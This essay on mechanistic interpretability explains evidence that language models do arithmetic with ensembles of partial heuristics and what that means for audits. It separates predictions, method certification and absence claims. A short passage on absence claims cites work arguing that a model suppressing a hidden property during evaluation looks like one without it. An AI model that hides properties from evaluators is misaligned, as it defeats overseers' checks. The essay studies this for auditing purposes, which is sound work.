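# Auditing and Predicting AI Models That Compute with Many Partial Heuristics

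## Partial rules, single procedures and the claims an audit makes

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers design the training, but they don't choose the billions of internal numbers that training sets, so a model can have a skill without anyone knowing how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computations inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do. It calls the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap".

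The simplest finding for such a study would be a single procedure, meaning one compact sequence of steps that gives the right answer for every input in its domain, as column addition does for whole numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), for example, report instead in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". A heuristic is a simple learned rule that responds to one pattern in the input and raises or lowers the score of certain outputs, without solving the whole task. A heuristic ensemble produces an answer by combining the effects of many such rules. An auditor who has to vouch for a model of this kind needs to know how it will behave on inputs unlike those in the tests, and whether anyone can certify its method.

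### What a test score leaves open

Suppose two pupils sit a test of two-digit sums and each gets 38 out of 40 right. One uses column addition. The other never learned it and uses rules of thumb. For 36 + 57, he has one rule that a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties comes to between 80 and 98, and another that a final 6 and a final 7 give a final 3. Only 83 and 93 fit both rules. He chooses 93 because a third rule says that large final digits put the total near the top of its range. None of these rules is a complete method of addition, and each applies to only a fraction of the sums on the test.

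The examiner can't tell from the equal scores whether the two children can now manage 436 + 257. The girl's column addition still works, with the same steps and one more column. The boy's rule about final digits also works and correctly gives a final 3, but his rule about thirties and fifties doesn't cover hundreds, and the examiner doesn't know whether he has other rules that do. An examiner who knew his rules could predict a good deal, including which digit he would get right. Column addition is correct for every pair of whole numbers, but it doesn't guarantee the girl's answers, because a child working through twelve columns may make a mistake.

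*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a similar real case. Benny was a twelve-year-old in a programme of individual study that let pupils advance once they scored 80 per cent on a test, and his teacher regarded him as one of her best pupils. In interviews he gave .3 + .4 as .07, because he added the digits and then counted the decimal places in both numbers. The same counting rule works for multiplication, and he correctly gave .2 × .3 × .4 as .024. He said fractions had "100 different kinds of rules". His test results didn't reveal these problems, partly because when he fell short of 80 per cent he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to agree with the key. This is a case study of one child, and some of his rules were plainly wrong, whereas the imaginary boy's were only narrow. But it establishes that a pupil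 can have a good test record while using a method no examiner would have approved.

Erlwanger discovered the rules by asking Benny to explain his work. Language models can also produce explanations, but the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models' written reasoning does not entirely match the process behind their answers. This is why researchers are interested in examining models' internal workings.

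### Looking inside a network

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists. In transformers, the usual design, each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block called a multi-layer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. Each neuron in this block computes a single number, its activation, from the block's input and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the block's output in proportion to that activation. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

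A single neuron can therefore implement a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues show one in Meta's Llama3-8B that activates strongly on subtraction prompts with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the tokens in that range. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", it raises the logits of both the correct answer, 158, and wrong answers in the same range, so other neurons have to distinguish between them.

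Researchers call the subset of components that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task a circuit, and they look for it by intervening in the computation. In activation patching, they replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" and inserting activations recorded on "the capital of Italy is". If replacing a component's activity shifts the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that differs between the two prompts. The comparison does not reveal how the model represents what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. In ablation, a cruder method, researchers switch a component off, or set its activity to zero or to an average, and see what changes. A small change does not prove that the component was idle, because other components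 sometimes take over its function, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* recounts.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an account of the internals matches what the network actually computes. Studies measure it differently. Nikankin and colleagues replace the activity of everything outside the circuit by its average over all arithmetic prompts and check how much of the correct answer's score survives. Let NL stand for the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, c for the circuit on its own, M for the whole model, and ∅ for the model with every component averaged out. Then

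F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅)).

In a hypothetical example, if NL is 1.0 for the whole model, 0.2 with everything averaged out and 0.9 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.2), or about 0.88. A value near 1 means that the circuit's components are enough, on average, to produce the behaviour on these prompts. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which circuits approximated a model's average behaviour on a task well but its behaviour on individual inputs poorly, and in which the score depended on how the researchers carried out the intervention. A high score also shows only where the computation happens, so someone still has to work out what the components do.

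The words "these prompts" matter as much as the score. In-distribution inputs are like those the model was trained or tested on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from them systematically. Llama3-8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts whose numbers and results fall within that range. A new sum from the range is in-distribution for their test. A sum of two six-digit numbers, each split into several tokens, is OOD, and a sum written in words in the middle of a story about a shop very likely is too.

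### The level that a heuristic ensemble puts in doubt

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register to explain three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information. The top level is what the device computes and why. A register adds because the rules shoppers expect a bill to follow (buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods doesn't change the total) define addition. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and adding from right to left with carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. Marr noted that a child and a register may use the same algorithm even though their physical machinery is completely different. He also held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, and that a task can usually be done by several algorithms, which tend to fail in very different ways under strain,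 so a device's failures are good evidence of which algorithm it uses.

A heuristic ensemble puts Marr's middle level, the algorithm, in doubt because there may be no account of the model's steps that is much shorter than a list of its parts. Anyone with access to the model can still describe the bottom level by reading every parameter and recording every activation. At the top level, "it adds" remains a fair description while most answers are right, though a model that gets some sums wrong strictly computes something near addition. Under Marr's definitions, the ensemble itself can count as a long algorithm, but the middle description then begins to merge with the bottom one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about neural networks in general. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, count the parallel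 use of heterogeneous mechanisms among the ways such models diverge from human cognition.

Good behaviour cannot establish whether a model follows a single procedure or many partial rules. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models and linguistics, reports that several of them objected that a model's match with people at the top level does not justify conclusions about the two levels below. The same objection applies when a model matches a textbook procedure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that behave identically, one through sound computation and the other through brittle heuristics.

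### Three claims an audit can make

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and gives each finding a period of validity that ends when changes to the system undermine the finding's assumptions. The claim "We understand how this model adds" is not specific enough to verify, because it could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

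An audit's claim could be a prediction about untested inputs, such as that the model will get at least 90 per cent of six-digit sums right. Such a claim is true if the model behaves as predicted on those inputs, whatever method it uses. For in-distribution inputs, a random sample and ordinary statistics are enough to support the claim. For out-of-distribution inputs, the auditor also needs a reason to think the test results will generalise, which knowledge of the mechanism could provide. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals. They consider it difficult, "arguably impossible", to predict behaviour accurately in new situations without examining the internals. That seems too strong for inputs only slightly different from those tested,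 since a tester who has watched accuracy fall steadily from two digits to five can extrapolate to six, at some risk. It is more plausible for rare or deliberately contrived inputs. The strongest claim would come from formal verification, a mathematical proof that the behaviour has a certain property on every input in a given distribution. Sharkey and colleagues consider this well beyond current interpretability for large general models.

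An auditor can correctly predict a model's results and still be wrong about how it produces them. The boy with the rules of thumb will do well on another test of two-digit sums, even though he does not add in columns and his rules fail beyond 99. The same can happen in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Lee and colleagues recall that popular datasets for this task allowed models to give the right label after seeing only one of the two sentences. If a model relies on this shortcut, a forecast of high accuracy on further items from the same dataset would be correct, but the claims that the model compares the sentences and that it contains no shortcut would both be false.

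Method certification is a justified claim that a model reaches its answers in a stated way, not just that the answers are right. The claim is true if the stated steps actually produce the answers on the inputs in question. Sometimes the method matters for its own sake. Lee and colleagues mention regulations that forbid certain decisions to draw on protected characteristics, and a lender who breaks such a rule is not excused because its borrowers repay their loans. Certifying a method requires causal evidence. If a model adds in columns, altering the internal quantity that represents the carry should change the next digit by one and leave the others alone (unless that digit was a 9), and nothing outside the proposed circuit should perform the same computation. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that explanations which credit a task to a small set of components can mislead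 when key validity checks are missing, and proposes a checklist for them.

Even careful experiments can fail to distinguish between two accounts of a model's method. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the Spanish article masculine might respond to "doctor", which would be biased, or to "male", which would not. An auditor can only tell which by testing inputs on which the two accounts differ, and those lie outside the training distribution. A model may also change its method from one variant of a task to the next. Quanta Magazine compares this to someone who checks the weather before brushing their teeth and always uses a hot pink toothbrush if it is raining. An auditor who certifies a model's method therefore has to specify which inputs the certificate covers.

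Within those limits, a certification can be sound and still predict poorly beyond them. Suppose the examiner has watched the girl add whole numbers and correctly certifies that she uses columns. Asked for 4 + 1.6, she lines up the digits at the right-hand edge and writes 2.0, the same answer Benny gave. The certificate for whole numbers is still correct, but a prediction that she would cope with decimals has failed, and so has any claim that she holds no faulty rule about numbers. Nikankin and colleagues met a milder version of the problem in Llama3-8B, where their account of the heuristics only slightly separated the sums the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Certification supports a prediction about new inputs only if we also assume that the method is correct for those inputs and that the model will still use it on them.

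An absence claim is a warranted claim that no mechanism of a stated kind exists anywhere in the model. One such mechanism, however rarely active, makes it false. Sharkey and colleagues describe a strong version, that nothing in the network would cause it to misbehave deliberately, and a more modest version about particular subjects. For example, if researchers could decompose a network into components and identify them all, even basic descriptions might show that none relates to bioweapons. The researchers could then conclude that the model probably cannot teach anyone to make them. For an ensemble, an absence claim must also state whether it covers harmful effects that arise only from many innocuous rules added together.

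Tests can refute a claim that a model lacks some property, but they can't easily support one. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural assurance, argues that even stronger efforts to draw out a hidden property do not verify its absence, because a model that suppresses the property during evaluation can behave the same as a model without it. Supporting the claim requires a search of the model's internals and grounds for believing that the search was complete.

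The examiner might suspect that the boy has memorised a leaked answer key. He has not, so it is true to say that he knows no such key, even though he will fail on longer sums and does not add in columns. This is harder to show. If he does equally well on a fresh paper, the examiner learns that he did not need the key for those sums, but not whether he has memorised it.

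## Evidence that language models compute with many partial rules

The most detailed evidence for heuristic ensembles comes from arithmetic, where it is clear what a single procedure would look like. Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used prompts of four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", so each model had to produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers. With both numbers between 0 and 300, Llama3-8B answered 95 per cent of prompts correctly on average, Llama3-70B 88, Pythia 43 and GPT-J 37. The experiments on how the models compute answers used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they explain less than half of the behaviour of Pythia and GPT-J.

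### From the whole model to single neurons

The researchers found the circuit by patching each component in turn, replacing its activity with its activity on an unrelated prompt. For example, they patched activity from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =" and measured how far probability moved from 158 towards 38. The components with large effects make up the circuit, and its faithfulness averages 0.96 across the four operations. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry information about the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the multi-layer perceptrons in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs 20, and its faithfulness is only 0.90. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal state, works well only at the equals sign and only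 from layer 16 onwards.

The researchers then patched neurons one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept the 200 most important neurons in each of the later layers, about 1.5 per cent of the total, and set the others to their averages. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, so they treated arithmetic as four circuits, each with 3,200 neurons spread over 16 layers.

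The prompt "226 − 68 =" shows how these parts work together. In the first layer, one neuron responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another responds to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the second number and the minus sign to the final position. The neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24. The prompt also fits many other rules of the kinds the researchers catalogued, including ones that favour results with 5 as the tens digit, results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and even results. Of the 31 numbers from 150 to 180, ten have 5 as the tens digit. Only 153 and 158 of those ten leave a remainder of 3, and of these two only 158 is even.

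Each active neuron adds a little to the logits of the tokens it favours, so the model doesn't eliminate candidates in that order or any other. 158 gets the highest total because all four rules favour it, while only three favour 153. The real sum involves far more neurons, with unequal weights. Some respond to a single operand and pass on a feature, such as the size of the first number, for later layers to use, rather than favouring an answer directly.

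### How a neuron gets its label

After looking at many activation patterns, the researchers drew up a list of rule types. A rule could concern a range, a remainder, a digit pattern (such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units) or two equal operands. Division has one more type, for neurons that promote a few unrelated results. An algorithm then compared every important neuron with every rule. If k of the possible prompts satisfy a rule, the algorithm takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and computes

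score = (number of those prompts that satisfy the rule) / k.

For a rule that promotes results directly, the algorithm first multiplies the activation by the neuron's effect on the correct answer's logit. It labels a neuron with a rule if the neuron's score for that rule is at least 0.6, and a neuron may get several labels. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operation, 91 per cent received at least one label. The researchers found no clear pattern in the rest.

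That percentage depends heavily on the threshold of 0.6, which allows a neuron to be labelled even if 40 per cent of its strongest prompts break the rule. The test is much easier to pass for broad rules than for narrow ones. By chance, an unrelated neuron would score about 0.01 on a rule that one prompt in a hundred satisfies, but about 0.5 on "the first number is even", where a modest lean towards even numbers would be enough for a label. Nobody has an independent record of what each neuron does, so the researchers chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand. They acknowledge that the rule types reflect what people can recognise. The 91 per cent is good evidence that most of the important neurons have some recognisable arithmetic pattern, but weaker evidence that the labels describe them precisely.

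### Removing the rules

The labels are based on patterns of activity, so the researchers ran two ablation experiments to test whether the labelled neurons also affect the model's answers. In one, they set all the neurons for one rule at a time to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfy the rule and 100 that don't, all of which the model had answered correctly before. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on the prompts that satisfy the rule, and by less on the others. The researchers give two reasons why it did not fall further. Some rules miss prompts they should cover, and each answer depends on several rules. In the example above, without the rule about the tens digit, 158 would compete with 168 and 178, which satisfy the other three rules equally well, but it would still be among the model's top answers.

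In the other experiment, the researchers listed the rules that each prompt satisfies, ablated the neurons that best match those rules, and checked whether the answer changed. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons matched to rules the prompt doesn't satisfy. This is the stronger result, because it means that someone who knows only the numbers in the prompt and the labels can pick out neurons the answer depends on. The effect appeared in all four models and was clearest in the two Llama models.

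Neither experiment rules out a more organised mechanism behind the neurons. If a compact procedure passed its intermediate results through thousands of neurons, removing those that help produce 158 would still spoil that answer and leave many others intact.

Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method during training. They examined published copies of Pythia from many stages of its training, starting at step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, and ending at step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept their labels to the end of training accounted for an average of 79 per cent of what all the heuristics contributed. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so they found no sign of an earlier mechanism. But Pythia is still poor at arithmetic,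 getting 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right on the test above. These results don't rule out that a stronger model might switch to a better method late in training.

### The same sums in words and code

All those prompts used only symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that all three rankings shared. In Llama-3-8B, a few hundred neurons per layer were enough to bring faithfulness close to that of the full model for addition and subtraction, as long as the attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact.

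Next they collected problems that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures mostly come from different activity in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment shows that the formats share a final stage, but it is less informative about where the failures begin. The copied neurons help to write out the answer, so their activity in a successful run already carries the right answer. Copying it would correct the output even if the model had gone wrong earlier, for instance when picking the numbers out of the story.

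The labels are also less stable across formats than the neurons are. For addition, 54 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, while for the other operations only 20 to 25 per cent did, although the partial overlap was well above chance. Accuracy can also differ between formats that share neurons. Llama-3-8B got 75 per cent of multiplications right in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in word problems. An auditor who had identified the rules on symbolic prompts would still need to test word problems, even though the model uses many of the same neurons for both.

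### Two board games

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of random legal moves. When a player places a disc, they flip any line of the opponent's discs between it and another of their own. The model receives only the moves, but linear probes can recover the state of each square from its activations, so the model must compute the state of the board from the moves.

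The 2024 case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one such rule. If a player has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the model shifts its estimates of who owns B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the estimate. Other neurons recognise arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and the researchers found neurons in three layers that identify 75 per cent of them almost without error. Their best guess was that the model uses many independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a succinct algorithm.

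An ensemble of partial rules can be very reliable. Othello-GPT's top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. Nikankin and colleagues, citing this work, point out that heuristics can be enough for a game on a fixed board, but no heuristic is likely to cover every possible sum.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 write-up of a later bachelor's thesis project, tested the neuron-level account more strictly. The project had found neurons that seemed to detect when particular discs should flip. The paper defined rules, each with a direction, a number of discs to flip and a disc at the end of the line, and matched neurons to them. For a given move, it then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activity of the rest with averages. If the remaining neurons were enough to compute the flips, the model should still have flipped the right discs.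 The model did no better than when every neuron was averaged out, except in later layers, where many neurons counted as relevant and so remained active.

The author calls this "mild evidence" against the view that individual neurons perform interpretable rules, and warns that the test covered only one narrow set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug. Removing neurons, as the arithmetic ablations did, shows that the model needs them. This test was more demanding because it kept only the selected neurons to see whether they were enough. The same project found a more regular mechanism in the attention heads, which approximately copy each disc's colour forward from earlier moves and give extra weight to the moves on which it flipped. This rough account matched the heads' output on 82 per cent of occupied squares.

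There is evidence that a chess network uses something closer to a procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's search program. They found that activity on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice, and that some attention heads carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. This is good evidence that a network can consider consequences within one pass, but it doesn't show how Leela chooses in quieter positions, where simpler rules might be enough.

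### More compact accounts of addition

Researchers had found compact algorithms in small networks before the work on heuristics appeared. The standard task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Place each number a on a circle of p positions, at the angle θ_a = 2πa/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and ordinary trigonometry gives the coordinates of the result:

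cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b.

A network that multiplies and adds these coordinates needs no table of answers or rules for special cases. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) credits Nanda and colleagues with discovering this algorithm in one-layer transformers in 2023. Other researchers named it the Clock and found that some networks use a different algorithm, the Pizza. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) found a less uniform method in a one-layer model trained on ordinary addition. The model split the task into parallel streams, one per digit, and used distinct algorithms for different digit positions.

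Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that general language models use a form of the Clock too. Ordinary numbers don't wrap round, so their account combines circles with a straight line to make a kind of helix. Each number a corresponds to nine quantities: a itself, plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its representation of the first number with one from a different sum. Inserting the real recorded activity raised the logit of the other sum's answer by up to 8.34, while inserting only the part captured by the helix raised it by 7.21, against 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They found that attention heads in layers 9 to 14 of GPT-J bring the two numbers' helices together, multi-layer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer.

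Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix study tested addition with numbers from 0 to 99, and GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of the sums right. In Nikankin and colleagues' test, with numbers up to 300, it got 23 per cent right. The helix study also found a sharp break at 100 in the way GPT-J represents numbers. So if GPT-J has a single procedure for addition, it fails on about a fifth of sums with smaller numbers and seems to stop working well at about the point where three-digit numbers begin. The helix also does worse than a generic statistical summary of the same model activity on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about a number.

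Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes what it calls an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, which the model uses for several tasks. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The module works separately on each circle, which represents a number's remainder for one period. For 8 + 6, it finds a remainder of 0 for period 2 and of 4 for both period 5 and period 10, and its neurons are grouped by circle. Changing the module's output changed the month the model chose, but the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect, and they call their causal story "compelling, but incomplete". Still, one mechanism used for sums, days and months looks more like a general routine than separate rules for each task would.

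Anthropic's account of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku lies somewhere in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel pathways for addition: one estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit. The boy with the rules of thumb did something similar for 36 + 57, but these two pathways together cover the whole task. *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method, which follows the steps of a "replacement model". The pathways need to be checked in the original model because the replacement's more interpretable parts only approximate the original's multi-layer perceptrons.

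### When many rules and one algorithm are the same thing

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts some of these findings into algorithmic evidence and heuristic evidence, but the two categories don't always exclude each other. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't loop within a single pass, so a short program that checks the 64 squares of a board one after another would have to become 64 separate checks that run in parallel. Someone who examined those checks one at a time would see many local rules. Theorists who study circuits face a similar problem, and they ask whether one short program could generate the circuit for every input size. If it could, the circuit's many parts express a single algorithm.

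The same test applies to addition. A child who adds in columns uses a table of a hundred single-digit facts, but we don't call that a bag of heuristics, because a short description explains where each fact belongs and how to combine them. For a language model, the question is whether a similarly short description generates the rules that researchers find in its neurons.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models that each respond to the digits in one column, and so may each implement a partial rule. In one test, they ran a model on 347 + 231, but replaced the activity of the units group with its activity on 261 + 512. The correct answers are 578 and 773, so if the group controls only the units digit, the model should answer 573. In such tests, Llama 3 8B gave the predicted answer 51 per cent of the time for units,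 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, between 15 and 34 per cent.

They suggest that Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics may partly be fragments of these digit circuits. A neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 responds to final digits of 4 and 9, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 responds to a hundreds digit of 9. In a check they describe as preliminary, they inspected some of the strongest neurons in each group and found that the rule usually matched the group's digit column. For example, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group. Naganna and colleagues' counts are consistent with this suggestion. Among the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B, labels for digit patterns in the result were the most common (808 on symbolic prompts), followed by remainders of the result (596) and its range (387).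 Goodfire's circles would also account for many of the remainder labels, because a neuron that serves the circle of period 5 activates at every fifth number.

In these cases, "a rule about remainders" and "a part of the units circuit" can both be correct descriptions of one neuron. They conflict only when they predict different results, as they do in several places, including the carry, which a complete column procedure must include. Baeumel and colleagues inserted units activity from 347 + 415, which involves a carry, into 347 + 231. The model shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new final digit but no carry, and much less towards 582. The digit groups therefore don't carry by themselves. Llama 3 8B handles such sums well, so some other part of the model must carry, and the column procedure is missing a step until someone finds that part.

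A compact account also leaves some neurons unexplained. Nikankin and colleagues show a subtraction neuron in Llama3-8B that favours results divisible by 8, such as 192, 384 and 576. This pattern matches no single column of digits and none of the four periods in the helix. The compact account can treat such neurons as noise if removing them spoils few answers, but if removing them spoils many, the model relies on rules that the account does not generate. Nikankin and colleagues take the latter view, and consider the Fourier features described in earlier work only part of a more complex mechanism.

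This evidence supports the claim that Llama 3 8B adds with many partial rules. It counts against the claim that the rules are unrelated, since many of them seem to draw on common representations of digits and remainders. No one has yet described a complete procedure that accounts for all the important neurons and for the model's errors.

### How far the evidence reaches

Almost all of this evidence concerns a single operation on two small numbers, which the model completes in one pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps can split a long calculation into many short ones, and the experiments don't show how it organises them. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to study. With both numbers between 0 and 300, there are only 90,601 pairs for each operation, so researchers can plot a neuron's activity for every pair and look for a pattern. They can't make such a plot for requests for medical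 advice, and the finding that 91 per cent of neurons have a recognisable pattern may not apply to such skills.

Most of the models also read a three-digit number as one token and have to produce the whole answer at once. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which read digits separately might work differently, because the methods people use depend on separating digits. Baeumel and colleagues tested one such model, Gemma 2 9B. When it had to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in each layer were sensitive to the hundreds, a smaller group to the tens, and none to the units. Since this model writes one digit at a time, it can leave the units for a later pass. Its task therefore differs from Llama's, and a list of Llama's rules would be a poor guide to how it does arithmetic.

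The models are also old. Naganna and colleagues and Goodfire published in 2026 but studied Llama models from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from the same year. Newer models may have larger ensembles, tidier procedures or a mixture of the two, and we cannot tell which from these experiments.

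## The argument that many partial rules defeat auditing

Nikankin and colleagues traced each arithmetic operation in Llama3-8B to 3,200 neurons, and arithmetic on small numbers is a tiny part of what the model can do. If its other skills work the same way, an auditor seems to face a list of rules with no end. Set out in steps, the argument that this defeats auditing is:

1. To predict behaviour that nobody has tested, or to certify a method, an auditor needs a description of the model that is shorter than a table of its outputs and that holds beyond the tests.
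2. A single procedure supplies such a description.
3. The shortest faithful account of a heuristic ensemble is a list of its rules, with the conditions under which each one applies and the weight it carries.
4. Nobody can complete or check that list in practice.
5. So neither aim is feasible for a model that computes with a heuristic ensemble.

The conclusion doesn't depend on premise 2, which only explains why a model that added in columns would be easier to audit. The argument also has a gap, because premise 1 requires a description that holds beyond the tests, while premise 3 is about a description faithful to the whole ensemble. A rough description might predict new behaviour well while leaving out many rules, so the conclusion follows only if rough descriptions are no use to an auditor.

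Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make nearly the whole argument, though about neural networks in general. They were responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what it should refuse) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking molecules, and to a driver who can't explain why he chose one parking space over the next, because countless small factors went into the choice. They call it just "an assumption" that AI reasoning consists of specific processes that people can grasp.

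### Thirty rules for addition

To examine the premises, suppose a model adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 using 30 rules. Ten rules concern the last digit. The rule for 3 applies when the last digits of the two numbers add up to 3 or 13, and gives one point to every answer that ends in 3. The other twenty rules concern the ranges 0 to 9, 10 to 19, and so on up to 190 to 199. Each applies when the sum is in its range, and gives one point to every answer in that range. The model chooses the answer with the most points.

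For 36 + 57, one rule gives a point to 3, 13, 23 and every other number ending in 3, and another gives a point to every number from 90 to 99. Only 93 gets two points. Each range contains exactly one number with any given last digit, so the 30 rules get all 10,000 possible sums right. The example assumes fairly capable rules, because determining whether a sum lies between 90 and 99 already requires much of the addition.

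If the model is now given 150 + 70, every answer ending in 0 gets a point, because both numbers end in 0. The sum is above the highest range, so no range rule applies and those answers tie. A second model has the same rules, except that its top range rule applies to any sum of 190 or more. That rule still favours answers from 190 to 199, so this model gives 190 two points and answers 190. In the test questions, neither number exceeds 99 and no sum exceeds 198, so "190 to 199" and "190 or more" cover the same questions. The two models therefore agree on all 10,000 test questions but behave differently once the sum reaches 200.

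An auditor who knows only the scores sees two perfect records. Column addition or a memorised table of 10,000 answers would produce the same record. The auditor therefore can't tell from the scores which rule a model uses, and has no firm basis for predicting 220, 190 or any other answer to 150 + 70.

An auditor who knows the rules can predict that both models will get every sum up to 199 right, including the 10,100 outside the test in which one number is above 99, such as 150 + 30. For sums of 200 or more, both models will get the last digit right. The second will always answer with a number in the 190s, so its answer to 436 + 257 will be 193, which is 500 too low. The auditor can predict a tie in the first model but not how the model will break it, since no tie arose in the test. In a real network, small differences between the weights would probably break the tie, which is why premise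 3 includes the weights as well as the rules.

It matters how the auditor learned the rules. On the test questions, both versions of the top range rule apply to the same 45 sums, so a label based on the inputs that most activate a neuron would be the same for both. Ablation wouldn't distinguish them either, because removing the rule would leave the same 45 answers tied in both models. The auditor has to examine how the network computes the rule's condition, or test the network on larger numbers. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a real example from a 2021 paper on BERT, an older language model. Researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated a particular neuron, but it vanished when they switched to another dataset.

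The example also supports looking inside models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks and argues that knowing the mechanism is most valuable when outward behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses. He compares this to debugging software, where a programmer can insert print statements and learn a little from each run, or use a debugger and discover at once that several assumptions were wrong. Reading the condition of one rule would distinguish the two adding models, which 10,000 test results can't do.

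### Whether an audit needs the whole description

Premise 1 is too strong if the auditor only wants to know about one property. For example, to support the claim that the first adding model never gets a last digit wrong, the auditor needs the ten last-digit rules and two general facts about the range rules: at most one of them applies at a time, and each covers ten consecutive numbers. The auditor doesn't need to know how many range rules there are or where the ranges begin.

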